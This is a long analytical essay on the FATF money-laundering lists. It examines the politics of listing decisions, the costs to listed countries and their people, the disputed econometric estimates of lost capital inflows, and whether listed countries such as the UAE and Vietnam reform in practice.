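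The most likely explanation is that a listing requires consensus. China, India and Brazil are all members, and none of them joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so any of them might have objected to listing it.

Russia still uses the lists. Its central bank's website has a copy of FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), the black list of June 2026. The copy was printed out four days after the plenary that adopted the list. It includes the call for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, both friends of Russia.

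### The United States evaluation

The United States has long let people set up companies without telling the authorities who really owns them. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Reporting began in January 2024, and FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on company ownership, Recommendation 24, from non-compliant to largely compliant.

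In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies and American owners. According to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, this removed the requirement for more than 99 per cent of the firms that had to report. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026) reports that the office recommended that the Treasury look for ways to deal with the resulting gaps, and that the Treasury disagreed. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent, by which time domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports. It also plans to delete the information it already holds on Americans.

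The assessors visited the United States in March 2026, and the FATF published their report on 1 December. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a commentary by a writer on offshore finance, the report rated nine of the eleven effectiveness outcomes high or substantial and 30 of the 40 Recommendations compliant or largely compliant. Company ownership got the lowest rating, as it had in 2016. So did supervision outside the financial sector, because lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duties to check for dirty money. Recommendation 24 fell back to partially compliant.

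The assessors criticized the exemption, writing that the government "did not demonstrate that the substantially narrowed reporting scope remains proportionate" to the risks. They expected about 11,667 foreign companies a year to report, whereas the original rule was meant to cover 32 million.

Before the result, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the country would "ever be grey listed". These ratings did not bring it close to listing.

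| Test for a review | Threshold | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technical ratings, out of 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Low or moderate outcomes, out of 11 | 9, with at least 2 low | 2, both low |
| Low outcomes, out of 11 | 6 | 2 |

The plenary put the country in enhanced follow-up, so it presumably also passed the test on core Recommendations. It has three years to fix the main problems, and the FATF says the fixes should include ending the exemption for American owners.

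Kuwait may find it hard to accept that it is on the grey list partly for the state of its register of company owners, while the United States, which has no working national register for its own companies, is not on the list. The comparison is a little unfair, because Kuwait came under review only after a bad evaluation. But it does show a gap in the thresholds, which count each outcome once, whatever the size of the country. A thief in any country can hide money behind a Delaware company, so the weakness behind one low rating for the United States could do more harm abroad than the weaknesses behind nine for South Sudan.

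A delegation could still nominate the United States for regressing, since it exempted nearly all firms from a rule it had won credit for. But the United States sits in the plenary that would decide whether to take up the nomination. The published criteria are therefore a good reply to the claim that the FATF marks its members by an easier standard, but a weaker one to the claim that powerful members are protected where the process depends on judgement.

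The marking of the United States doesn't look especially lenient. The Asia/Pacific and Caribbean bodies carried out the evaluation jointly with the FATF (ABC Color, *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos*, 2026), so outsiders helped judge the most powerful member. The OECD, which has its own standard on sharing tax information, had also rated the country only partially compliant on ownership information that June (Pinner, *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*, 2026).

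A critic could still say that the standard rewards what the countries that wrote it care about. The United States got the top rating for its sanctions against the financing of weapons, after 546 investigations in five years into possible breaches of its rules on North Korea and Iran, according to *FATF “미, 5년간 북한 관련 금융기관 68건 조사…2천100만 달러 자산 동결* (함, 2026). Thomson called the American system strong and in many ways world-leading.

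Canada, another G7 member, did even better. It moved to regular follow-up in 2026, although its lawyers remain outside its anti-money-laundering law, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). Canada also got some of its weaker marks for company ownership and money laundering prosecutions.

### Myanmar and its friends

Critics also say that governments use the lists to reward friends and punish enemies, and Myanmar's history can seem to fit that claim. The FATF took the country off its blacklist in 2016, during a transition towards civilian government, and relisted it in October 2022, twenty months after the army seized power (AP's *Myanmar downplays blacklisting by money laundering watchdog* (2022)).

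The FATF gives another reason for the timing. According to its account, circulated by Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026), Myanmar agreed to an action plan in February 2020, a year before the coup. The plan expired in September 2021, and the FATF acted a year later because Myanmar had still not dealt with most of the items.

Those dates fit the FATF's rules fairly well, but the rules also left it a choice. The FATF has been more patient with Haiti, for instance. Myanmar's place in the drug trade might justify the difference, or its generals may have had fewer allies in the FATF.

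By 2026 listed outsiders seemed to have more support within the FATF. On 30 October, as the plenary was ending, Reuters reported that Japan was pressing for Myanmar's removal, citing a senior Japanese official and another person with knowledge of the matter. Removal would make it easier for companies to do business there. The next day a spokesman for Myanmar's government told Reuters that the United States, China, Japan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, all FATF members, recognised the country's efforts.

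Japan's finance ministry then denied the report, telling Reuters that Japan was not seeking Myanmar's removal and wanted the country to strengthen its measures against money laundering. Reuters went back to one of its two sources, who stood by the story, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *日本财政部否认推动将缅甸移出反洗钱黑名单*.

Myanmar stayed on the black list, and the FATF toughened its statement about scams originating there. If Japan did press for removal, it failed, which is some evidence against the charge of bargaining, though governments might have bargained over smaller things. According to an earlier notice from the Security Bureau, the FATF said in February 2026 that it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by June. In October it set a new date of February 2027. Myanmar had made some progress by June, which may fully explain the later date, but the FATF keeps its discussions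 confidential, so outsiders can't check.

Under the consensus rule, a few objections can hold up a new listing but can't end an existing one, so friends are probably more useful to a country before it is listed than after. This would explain why Russia has stayed off the lists and Myanmar has stayed on.

Published plans and ratings limit this kind of politics because they force members to argue about particular reforms, but they don't remove suspicion. Pakistan blamed Indian lobbying for its grey-listing from 2018 to 2022, and it probably noticed when the FATF approved an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as its next vice-president in June 2026 (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)).

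### Remittances, aid and charities

Many of the people who are hurt by a listing have no influence over the laws that caused it. A woman from Mandalay who cleans offices in Singapore and sends her parents $200 a month, for example, didn't choose Myanmar's military government and can't make it prosecute money launderers. She would be convincing if she complained about consent, though Myanmar's generals are not very convincing when they do.

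The FATF replies that its measures shouldn't affect her. Even for Myanmar, it asks that enhanced checks not disrupt remittances, humanitarian aid or legitimate charity work, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). But banks still have to pay for the checks.

Suppose a charity makes one $50,000 transfer a month to a clinic in Myanmar, and its bank charges $40 for each. An enhanced check takes two hours of staff time at $50 an hour, so the bank loses $60 on every transfer, or $720 a year. The FATF's sentence about humanitarian aid does not change these figures. The bank might keep the charity as a customer if it could charge $100 a transfer, or if its supervisor told it that a lighter check would do.

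Charities have trouble with banks even where no listing is involved. The Charity & Security Network, an American group, wrote a shadow report, an unofficial counterpart to the official evaluation of the United States. The podcast AML Conversations discussed the report's findings on how US government actions since 2016 have affected charities' access to banking, particularly for humanitarian groups working in high-risk places. If the trouble comes partly from national laws and banks' practices, taking Myanmar off the black list wouldn't end it.

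A government can also use the standard against charities it dislikes. Recommendation 8 asks countries to protect non-profit organisations from abuse by terrorists. A minister who wants to silence a human rights group could make it disclose every donor and say that the FATF requires this. The FATF accepts that its standards can do harm and runs a project on reducing their unintended consequences. The project addresses the objection about results only if the harm falls.

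The FATF's defenders also argue that people outside the club gain from a cleaner financial system, and some clearly do. According to The Tribune, Thomson said that the victims of scam compounds, including the workers forced to run the frauds, came from more than 100 jurisdictions. If pressure on Myanmar closed some compounds, a retired teacher in Kenya might keep her savings. Like the cleaner in Singapore, she had no say in the FATF's rules, but their interests conflict.

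The evidence that the whole system has become cleaner is weaker. FATF figures from about 2022, reported by the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek, show that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But the figure for effectiveness was only 21 per cent, and better laws benefit outsiders only if they are used.

Outsiders may also gain most from reforms in the countries where stolen money ends up. ABC Color reports that the number of international requests for legal assistance in cases of laundering, terrorist financing and confiscation was about 300 per cent higher in the American evaluation than in 2016. An Angolan prosecutor who traces stolen public money to a company in Delaware might get more help from the ownership reports that the US Treasury plans to delete than from some reforms in Angola's own action plan.

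## How much a listing costs a country

Estimates of how grey-listing affects the money coming into a country range from no detectable effect to a fall of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They are based on similar public data on many of the same countries, and differ mainly because the researchers chose different sets of countries and quarters, and different ways of estimating what would have happened without the listing.

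Most of the studies measure inflows, the foreign money that arrives in a country over a quarter. The money might come from a German firm building a factory (direct investment), a London fund buying government bonds (portfolio investment) or a New York bank lending to a local one.

### The dispute over bank lending

The main statistical evidence that banks pull back from listed countries comes from Morse's 2019 article. She used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what a country's banks owe to banks abroad. She tested whether each country's banks owed less in the quarters it spent on the list than in its other quarters, controlling for other things that affect lending, such as inflation, growth and government debt.

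Morse estimated that the amount a country's banks owed abroad fell by about 14.5 per cent after a listing (a coefficient of −0.157 in logarithms). If the banks had owed $10 billion, they would owe about $1.45 billion less. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

Case-Ruchala and Nance thought the fall looked too big. They calculated that the median country's bank liabilities fell by about 10 per cent in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and it would be odd if a list that asks banks to do almost nothing did more damage than that. (The comparison is shakier than it looks, because the median fall rises to about 14 per cent once they leave out 13 countries where liabilities more than tripled.)

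Reruns of Morse's model showed that missing data mattered more than anything else. Statistical software usually drops any observation that lacks a value for one of the control variables. Morse's data started with 3,288 observations, each covering one country in one quarter, but the model used only 656, which included just ten of the 47 listed countries. The table gives the results of the reruns.

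| Version | Observations | Coefficient | Change in bank liabilities | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model | 656 | −0.157 | −14.5% | Yes |
| Same observations, no control variables | 656 | −0.148 | −13.8% | Yes |
| More countries, no control variables | 2,680 | −0.029 | −2.9% | No |
| Gaps in the control variables filled with estimates | 2,500 | +0.047 | +4.8% | No |

Removing the control variables hardly changed the estimate for the 656 observations, so Case-Ruchala and Nance could do without them and add back the countries with missing data. The estimate then shrank by four-fifths. The large loss seems to be limited to the ten listed countries with good statistics.

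Those ten countries may really have suffered. Countries that publish full financial data may also do more business with foreign banks, and Morse's argument was about countries that compete for foreign money. But the average effect across all listed countries looks much smaller.

The true average effect may not be zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2,680 observations runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent. Such an interval is built so that it would contain the true average in 95 out of 100 repeats of the study. This version is therefore hard to reconcile with an average loss of 14 per cent, but it is consistent with one of 5 per cent.

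Case-Ruchala and Nance also tried a newer method, which the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published in 2021. The standard method can use countries already on the list as a benchmark for newly listed ones, which gives a misleading answer if the harm from listing builds up over time. The newer method compares each batch of newly listed countries with countries the FATF never listed, then averages the results. For this analysis, Case-Ruchala and Nance extended the data back to 2000 and counted listings up to 2020.

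They again found no significant effect on bank liabilities, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 26 per cent. Morse's estimate of 14.5 per cent is well within that range. The newer method avoids a real flaw, but many batches contain too few countries to distinguish a serious loss from none. Case-Ruchala and Nance acknowledge the small batches and don't claim to have proved that listing has no effect.

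Listing had no significant effect on portfolio inflows or direct investment in any version of the analysis. World Bank aid fell significantly when gaps in the data were filled with estimates, but not when the gaps were left alone or the newer method was used. In two versions, residents of listed countries sent less portfolio money abroad, the opposite of capital flight.

### The IMF estimate

The 7.6 per cent figure comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). They began with 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and added up all inflows, including direct investment, portfolio investment and bank lending. Gaps in the data left 81 countries in the main analysis, 28 of which the FATF had listed.

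Kida and Paetzold had too many possible control variables. Capital moves for dozens of reasons, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, and any of them might matter in a different form, such as last year's value or its square. This gave them 2,842 candidates. They chose among these with lasso, a form of regression that penalizes each variable it uses and so keeps only the most useful ones.

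They ran lasso twice, once to find the variables that predict inflows and once to find those that predict a listing, then put both sets into an ordinary regression. The second run is needed because a variable such as a falling credit rating might predict inflows only weakly but listings strongly. If lasso ran only once and dropped that variable, the estimated effect of a listing would include the effect of the rating.

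Kida and Paetzold estimated that inflows fell by 7.55 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a confidence interval from 4.57 to 10.53 per cent. Quarterly GDP is about a quarter of the yearly figure. The estimate is an average for the seven quarters from three before the listing to three after it. The interval describes the uncertainty about that average, so many individual countries could have declines outside it, although Kida and Paetzold write that most would be within it.

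The estimate is very large: Kida and Paetzold report that only a quarter of the emerging and developing countries had a quarterly fall that large during the global financial crisis. The estimate is also larger than some earlier ones. Kida and Paetzold summarise a study of Latin America and the Caribbean by Farías and de Almeida (2014), which found that listing reduced direct investment by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of GDP. Their own figure for direct investment alone is 3 per cent of GDP.

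Some of their choices probably pushed the figure up. They counted the harsher blacklist of 2000 to 2006 as grey-listing. The result also depends on how many quarters they included. The fall was 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side of the listing and 8.2 per cent with four. Listing quarters made up less than 1 per cent of their observations, so a few countries in trouble could have moved the result a lot.

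### The 2026 estimate

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP after a listing. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had listed, using data on capital flows and foreign exchange from 2000 to 2024. They also used records of payment messages between banks from 2010 to 2017, which cover many more countries.

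They used lasso in much the same way and then added two other methods. One is double machine learning, which removes the predictable part of both inflows and listings:

1. Divide the countries into five groups.
2. Train a program on four of the groups to predict two things from interest rates, credit ratings and so on: how much money a country will receive, and how likely it is to be near a listing.
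3. Use the program on the fifth group, and subtract its predictions from what actually happened.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then check whether countries with a surprising listing also had surprisingly low inflows.

Suppose the program predicts inflows of 6 per cent of GDP and the country receives 4 per cent. The surprise is −2 percentage points. If such shortfalls tend to coincide with listings that the program didn't predict, the listings may have caused them. The method allows for complicated relationships between the variables, but it can only remove influences that are recorded in the data.

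The other method, regression discontinuity in time, compares the same country just before and just after the FATF publishes its list. Lagarda and Verastegui fitted one trend line to the four quarters before publication and another to the quarters from publication onwards, then measured the gap between the lines at the publication date. If inflows were already falling by a steady 0.2 points a quarter, the trend lines account for that decline, and only a sudden extra drop counts as the effect of the list.

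| Method | Bank payments received | Capital inflows |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, average around the listing | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Double machine learning, average around the listing | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| Regression discontinuity, drop at the listing | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Regression discontinuity, rise at removal | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The figures are percentages of quarterly GDP. All three methods show falls, and the estimates are much more plausible than the IMF's. The falls were larger in emerging and developing economies (2.5 per cent of GDP for capital inflows, against 1.2 per cent in advanced economies) and somewhat larger in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. These results fit the possibility that Morse's ten countries did lose lending.

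Lagarda and Verastegui tested whether something else that happens whenever the FATF meets could explain the drops. They found no jump in oil prices, American interest rates or market volatility at the time of listings. They also reassigned the listing dates at random to other FATF meetings 500 times, and the estimated drops were close to zero. This is good evidence that the timing of the meetings doesn't explain the drops, but it doesn't rule out trouble in the listed countries themselves, such as a banking scandal in the same quarter.

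The results also rest on fewer cases than the number of countries suggests. When Lagarda and Verastegui left out countries that the FATF had listed more than once, 13 listings remained for bank payments and 25 for capital inflows. The falls were still there but a little smaller. The paper also reports 12,846 observations for its double machine learning estimate for capital inflows, but 86 countries over 100 quarters can supply at most 8,600.

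Their finding that countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list is less certain. The range covers estimates from different versions of the model but leaves out the uncertainty within each version. For capital inflows, the confidence interval for the recovery runs from 0.1 to 1.6 per cent of GDP, while the original fall was 1.4 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with almost no recovery or with a full one. For bank payments, the paper gives two standard errors for the same estimate, and the recovery isn't statistically significant with the larger one.

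### Payments and development aid

If banks checked a country's customers more closely, payments would be affected before factories or bonds. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) studied monthly counts of customer payments on the Swift network from 2004 to 2014 and, according to Kida and Paetzold, found that a listed country received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from the rest of the world. The number it sent didn't change consistently, and payments between two listed countries didn't fall.

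This is some of the better evidence that listing has an effect, because the data are monthly and measure something banks control. The pattern is a little puzzling, though, if banks are mainly wary of money arriving from listed countries, since one would expect payments sent from those countries to fall too. The data also count a $200 remittance and a $20 million payment for wheat as one payment each. If the missing payments were mostly small, a country could lose a tenth of its payments but very little of their total value, though the loss would still matter a great deal to the families waiting for them.

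The evidence on aid is weaker. Lagarda and Verastegui report that De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023) found grey-listing was associated with less development aid and less lending from multilateral banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance could reproduce a fall in World Bank aid only when gaps in the data were filled in. In the IMF study, official lending and other official inflows fell by 0.9 per cent of quarterly GDP, the smallest fall of any category. Donors also cut aid after coups and corruption scandals, which are more common in countries with weak financial laws.

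### Why the answers differ

Missing data explain most of the gap between Morse and her critics, but other problems affect all the studies.

Morse's data start in 2010, the year of the first modern lists, and some countries were already listed when the data began. Syria and Yemen have been listed ever since, so data from 2010 onwards contain no unlisted quarters for comparison. Kenya left the list in June 2014, so its only unlisted quarters come after its removal.

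Suppose a country receives $100 million a quarter before a listing, $90 million during it and $96 million afterwards. A researcher with data from before the listing will measure a loss of $10 million a quarter. If the data start on the day of the listing, the researcher can compare only the $90 million with the $96 million, and will measure a loss of $6 million.

Investors can also react before the FATF announces anything. The evaluation report usually comes out more than a year before a listing, and a bank that reads it may act before the plenary. Lagarda and Verastegui estimated that bank payments fell by 1.55 per cent of GDP when they used the first public announcement as the starting date, and by 1.25 per cent when they used the formal listing. Measuring only the sudden drop on publication day misses any money that left earlier. Averaging over several quarters on either side includes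 those early departures, but also losses that the bad report would have caused without a listing.

The hardest problem in measuring this cost is that the FATF lists weak countries, which lose foreign money for many other reasons. It listed Greece, for example, in February 2010, two months before the Greek government asked for a bailout. Investors were fleeing Greek debt, and probably few of them were thinking about money laundering rules.

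Greece is in some of the IMF study's estimates. Kida and Paetzold controlled for credit ratings, using those from a year earlier so that the listing itself couldn't have changed them. For Greece, that means the ratings of early 2009, before most of the bad news. Comparing a country with itself over time accounts for weaknesses that never change, such as a poor location, but not for a crisis that arrives in the same few months as the listing. This makes listing look more harmful than it is.

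The researchers also measured effects over different periods. Kida and Paetzold found that inflows dropped sharply at the listing and then recovered. Case-Ruchala and Nance mostly averaged over the whole time a country spent on the list, typically nearly four years. If a country's inflows fell by 2 per cent of GDP for the first four quarters and then returned to normal for the remaining ten, the average fall over the whole listing would be less than 0.6 per cent of GDP, which would be hard to detect. So a real but short-lived loss could produce both results.

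### A country with a quarterly GDP of $20 billion

Consider an invented country that produces $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year. If the FATF lists it, the 2026 estimate implies the following:

- **Each quarter:** inflows fall by between 1.3 per cent of $20 billion, which is $260 million, and 2.6 per cent, which is $520 million.
- **Over a year:** if the fall lasts for four quarters, the country receives between $1.04 billion and $2.08 billion less than it otherwise would.
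- **After removal:** if 70 per cent of the smaller loss comes back, inflows stay $78 million a quarter below normal. If only 40 per cent of the larger one does, they stay $312 million below.

With the IMF estimate, the loss would be $1.51 billion a quarter, or about three to six times as much.

The gap between the two studies narrows if we also count money leaving the country. In their simpler before-and-after comparison, Kida and Paetzold found that inflows fell by about 6 per cent of quarterly GDP, but residents also sent less money abroad, by an amount equal to about 3 per cent of GDP. The net loss was about 3 per cent, or $600 million in this example. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell by 1.4 per cent at the listing and that money leaving the country instead rose by 1.2 per cent, for a net loss of about 2.7 per cent, or $530 million.

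Lagarda and Verastegui also give a yearly cost of about 1.1 per cent of GDP, which would be $880 million here. They scaled the quarterly effects by the share of the sample's GDP produced in listed quarters, so this figure includes years when countries weren't on the list. For a country listed all year, the quarterly percentages are the right ones to use.

These amounts are money that didn't come in, not lost income. If a foreign fund doesn't buy $50 million of the country's bonds, the country goes without $50 million now but also doesn't have to pay it back. It loses whatever it would have gained from having the money. Suppose $1.5 billion less comes in over a year, and local firms replace it by borrowing at home at an interest rate 3 percentage points higher. They pay an extra $45 million a year, or about 0.06 per cent of the country's GDP.

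The cost would be higher if the firms couldn't replace the money, because some factories and roads wouldn't get built. It could be much higher in a country already short of foreign currency. Kida and Paetzold point out that a sudden loss of inflows could push a vulnerable country into a balance of payments crisis, in which it can't pay for its imports or foreign debts, and force it to ask the IMF for a loan. The same percentage fall in inflows could therefore do far more harm in Haiti than in Kuwait.

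### What the studies agree on, and a better test

Studies of the few quarters around a listing mostly find that less money comes into the country, and the Swift data are consistent with this. The loss seems to be larger in emerging economies. A reasonable guess is that inflows typically fall by 1 to 3 per cent of quarterly GDP, though part of the fall is probably due to other problems at the time. The studies don't support the claim that the average country has a large loss throughout its listing.

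Adding more control variables is unlikely to improve the estimates much. Researchers need a comparison group of countries that were just as weak but weren't listed, and the FATF's rules could provide one. Since October 2024, a cut-off of $10 billion in broad money has decided whether most badly rated countries face active review or go into the pool. Countries just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise be similar.

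Researchers could take every country that fails the ratings tests in the current round and has, say, $5 billion to $20 billion in broad money, then compare how inflows and Swift payments change in the countries above and below the $10 billion line. They should keep the countries above the line that avoid listing by fixing their problems in time, because leaving them out would again compare the weakest countries with everyone else. They should also publish their choice of countries and measurements before seeing the results, since much of the present dispute comes from those choices.

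The main difficulty is the small number of countries. Suppose there are 12 on each side of the line, and payments to a typical country rise or fall by about 10 per cent for unrelated reasons. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so only a gap of 8 points or more would stand out clearly. Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a fall of 7 to 10 per cent, which would be close to the smallest the test could detect.

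With payment records for individual pairs of banks, researchers could check whether a New York bank cut its business with a bank in a listed country by more than its business with a bank in a similar unlisted one. That would control for anything that affects all of the New York bank's foreign business, such as a new compliance chief or a rise in American interest rates. Researchers would need permission from Swift and the banks, which hold these records.

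## Whether listed countries change more than their laws

If a listing costs a country foreign money, the FATF should be able to show what was gained. Morse found that listed countries pass laws against terrorist financing sooner than others. But a law does little to deter money launderers unless banks report them and prosecutors take the cases.

### Good laws and weak results

The worldwide figures of 76 per cent for laws and 21 per cent for effectiveness come from the FATF's first public tally of how well countries were meeting its standards, published in April 2022 (FATF 2022). It covered 120 of the 205 jurisdictions then in the network. The chart behind the figures seems to average ratings rather than count countries, so the table also shows what the figures mean for an average country.

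| Group | Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant | Outcomes rated high or substantial |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% (34 of 40) | 43% (about 5 of 11) |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% (29 of 40) | 14% (1 or 2 of 11) |
| All 120 | 76% (30 of 40) | 21% (about 2 of 11) |

Results were especially poor where they depended on thousands of private firms. About half of the jurisdictions had adequate laws for finding out who owns a company, but only 9 per cent used them effectively. Ninety-seven per cent got a low or moderate rating for the checks that banks, lawyers, estate agents and others make on their customers.

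The gap between laws and results is probably a bit smaller than it looks. When a country fixed a law after its evaluation, the FATF raised its technical ratings but left its effectiveness ratings unchanged. Such updates lifted the share of countries with a good rating on Recommendation 1, which covers understanding risk, from just over 50 per cent to 75 per cent. eucrim's *MONEYVAL* reports 193 technical upgrades among Moneyval's members alone. So the tally could compare a country's 2020 law with a 2015 judgement of its police.

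More recent figures also show a gap between law and enforcement. FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of jurisdictions have the required laws and institutions. FATF (2025) found that 69 per cent of assessed jurisdictions had "major or structural deficiencies" in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism. The law firm White & Case, in *The evolving threat of terrorist financing*, gives the total as 194 jurisdictions, so about 134 fell short. The 69 per cent probably combines the two lower ratings, moderate and low, and so includes some countries that do bring cases. It is still a poor record more than twenty years after the Security Council ordered every state to make terrorist financing a crime.

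The least developed countries do worst. The 84 per cent that Thomson reported in October 2026 counts only outcomes given the lowest of the four ratings, so fewer than one in six was rated moderate or better. The plenary that month agreed to tailor its assessments of low-capacity countries so that they can prioritise the most useful reforms, according to The Tribune.

Some rich countries haven't even passed the laws that the FATF standard requires. The FATF's annual report says that seven members, which together produce more than half of the world's GDP, scored below 50 per cent on their rules for lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies.

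### Laws written for the assessors

Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri, a legal scholar who writes about African countries and the FATF, argues that governments with little say in the standard comply because they feel pushed, and so tend to comply only on paper. Sharman similarly argued in *The Money Laundry* (2011) that poor countries adopted the rules because of blacklists, imitation and competition for a good name, with little evidence that the rules reduced crime.

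A government might pass a law and stop there because passing it is easier than enforcing it. A justice ministry can borrow a model law from an international organisation, and parliament can pass it in a few months. Enforcement takes accountants, trained judges and computer systems that need funding every year. It may also lead investigators to a minister's relatives.

The FATF's own findings support much of this. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their risk assessment in the year before the assessors' visit, and about a third of those had finished it in the last six months before the visit. Many governments therefore had no time to act on what they had learned. The FATF concluded that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and don't focus on results.

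Rich countries can also change their laws before their practices. In November 2024 Australia's parliament extended its money laundering rules to lawyers, accountants and estate agents. Legal 500's *Out Of The Grey* (2026), a commentary written before Australia's evaluation, argues that the new law makes a grey-listing very unlikely. But firms can rely on the old identification procedures until 31 March 2029, so the commentary predicts that assessors will see little change in how firms check customers.

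The FATF replies that it added effectiveness ratings to its 2013 method to deal with this problem. A country with model laws and no prosecutions can now be grey-listed for poor results alone. The FATF also points out that most other international standard-setters check only the rules. This is a good reply, and the critics' best evidence that countries comply only on paper comes from those ratings.

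Governments can still try to inflate their results. For example, police could pursue easy cases, such as burglars who paid stolen cash into their own accounts, and leave corrupt officials alone. Under the method for the current round, assessors should look for cases that match the country's main risks, so that minor ones no longer improve its rating.

A low rating also doesn't show why a country is failing. A government that doesn't want to prosecute may respond to pressure, but one that can't afford investigators needs money and training. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) argues that the British presidency's campaign against fraud will succeed only if the countries where the fraud originates have the means to act.

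There is some evidence that listed countries do more than pass laws. According to NGM's *About the FATF*, which summarises the FATF's annual report for 2024–25, 11 grey-listed countries notably improved their money laundering investigations and prosecutions, and 15 improved supervision and the work of private firms. About two dozen countries were on the list at the time. The Tribune reports that Monaco had increased its seizures of suspected criminal property before its removal from the list in October 2026, and that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had become better at identifying and investigating terrorist financing.

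These are the FATF's own judgements, and it has an interest in showing that listing works. We also can't tell from them what the countries would have done without a listing. Canada, which the FATF never listed, went from 11 weak technical ratings in 2016 to four in 2026. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) adds that assessors rated Canada substantial on six of the eleven outcomes and moderate on the other five.

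Once the current round of evaluations has covered more countries, researchers will be able to run a better test. They could again compare listed countries with equally weak unlisted ones, this time by how much their effectiveness ratings improved, allowing for changes in the method between rounds.

### Why nobody can show a fall in laundering

Even a country with excellent ratings can't prove that criminals launder less money there. Launderers hide what they do, so all the totals are guesses. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 per cent of world output, with a range of 2.1 to 4 per cent. If the FATF's rules had cut laundering by a tenth, the drop would have been about 0.3 per cent of world output, too small to detect when the range is nearly two percentage points wide.

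Governments can count suspicious-transaction reports, prosecutions and seizures, but these mainly measure the work of banks and police. If banks in Nepal send twice as many reports next year, the cause may be more laundering or more careful bank clerks.

Records of the underlying crimes have the same problem. Thomson said in October 2026 that around 70 per cent of scam victims don't report the crime. If scammers in one country take $100 million in a year and victims report 30 per cent of it, recorded fraud is $30 million. If scammers take $90 million the next year but a new hotline raises the reported share to 40 per cent, recorded fraud rises to $36 million even though actual fraud has fallen.

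If Dubai becomes stricter, criminals may also move some of their money to another city, and the world total may not change. Nearly every government adopted the standard within about two decades, so there is no large group of countries without it for comparison.

Critics who say the whole system has failed can't show that laundering would have been no higher without it, and the FATF has the same difficulty in claiming success. But we can observe how governments behave after a listing, and their behavior varies widely.

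### The United Arab Emirates

Dubai, the largest city in the United Arab Emirates, is a centre for gold, property and offshore business. The UAE received a poor evaluation in 2020, and its government set up an office in 2021 to coordinate the response. The FATF put the country on the grey list in March 2022. Among other things, it wanted the UAE to send more requests for evidence to foreign investigators, get more suspicious-transaction reports from gold dealers and estate agents, and bring more money laundering prosecutions.

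The United Arab Emirates fined firms, set up special courts for financial crime and handed over some well-known suspects, including Sanjay Shah, a British trader wanted in Denmark for a tax fraud of more than $1 billion. The FATF removed the country from its grey list in February 2024, after 23 months. The FATF's annual report names the Emirates among eight jurisdictions that had made major reforms and shown a high-level political commitment to keep them.

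Critics thought the United Arab Emirates came off the FATF's list too early. In 2023 an Emirati court had refused to extradite Atul and Rajesh Gupta, two businessmen accused of large-scale corruption in South Africa. In April 2024 the European Parliament voted against taking the country off the EU's own list, and the EU removed it only in 2025. In May 2024 a group of news organisations published *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation based on leaked property records, which found that property owners in Dubai included alleged money launderers, fugitives and people under sanctions.

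The leaked records came mostly from 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of how well the reforms had worked by 2024. But they show how limited the FATF's test is, because a thief who bought a villa in Dubai with stolen money in 2015 could have kept it while the government completed its plan. The next evaluation should make it clearer whether the prosecutions continued after the pressure ended.

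The Emirates don't seem to have been losing much money. Foreign direct investment rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to about $31 billion in 2023, by the UN trade body's count, while the country was still on the list. It might have risen further without the listing, but the government was probably acting more to protect Dubai's reputation as a financial centre than to recover losses.

### Vietnam

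The FATF grey-listed Vietnam in June 2023, and the deadlines in the country's action plan had passed by the time the FATF issued its warning in October 2026.

Foreign investment kept rising in Vietnam too. Foreign companies actually carried out about $23 billion of direct investment there in 2023 and $25 billion in 2024, according to the national statistics office. Many foreign investors in Vietnam, such as Samsung, build factories, and a company that makes phones won't move its assembly lines because of an FATF statement. A listing causes trouble for Vietnam's banks, but it doesn't threaten the country's main business as it does Dubai's.

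Vietnam's government may also not want some of the reforms. For example, the FATF's plan called for Vietnam to ensure the independence of its financial intelligence unit, an odd requirement for a one-party state. It's hard to tell from outside how much of the delay comes from reluctance and how much from ordinary bureaucratic slowness.

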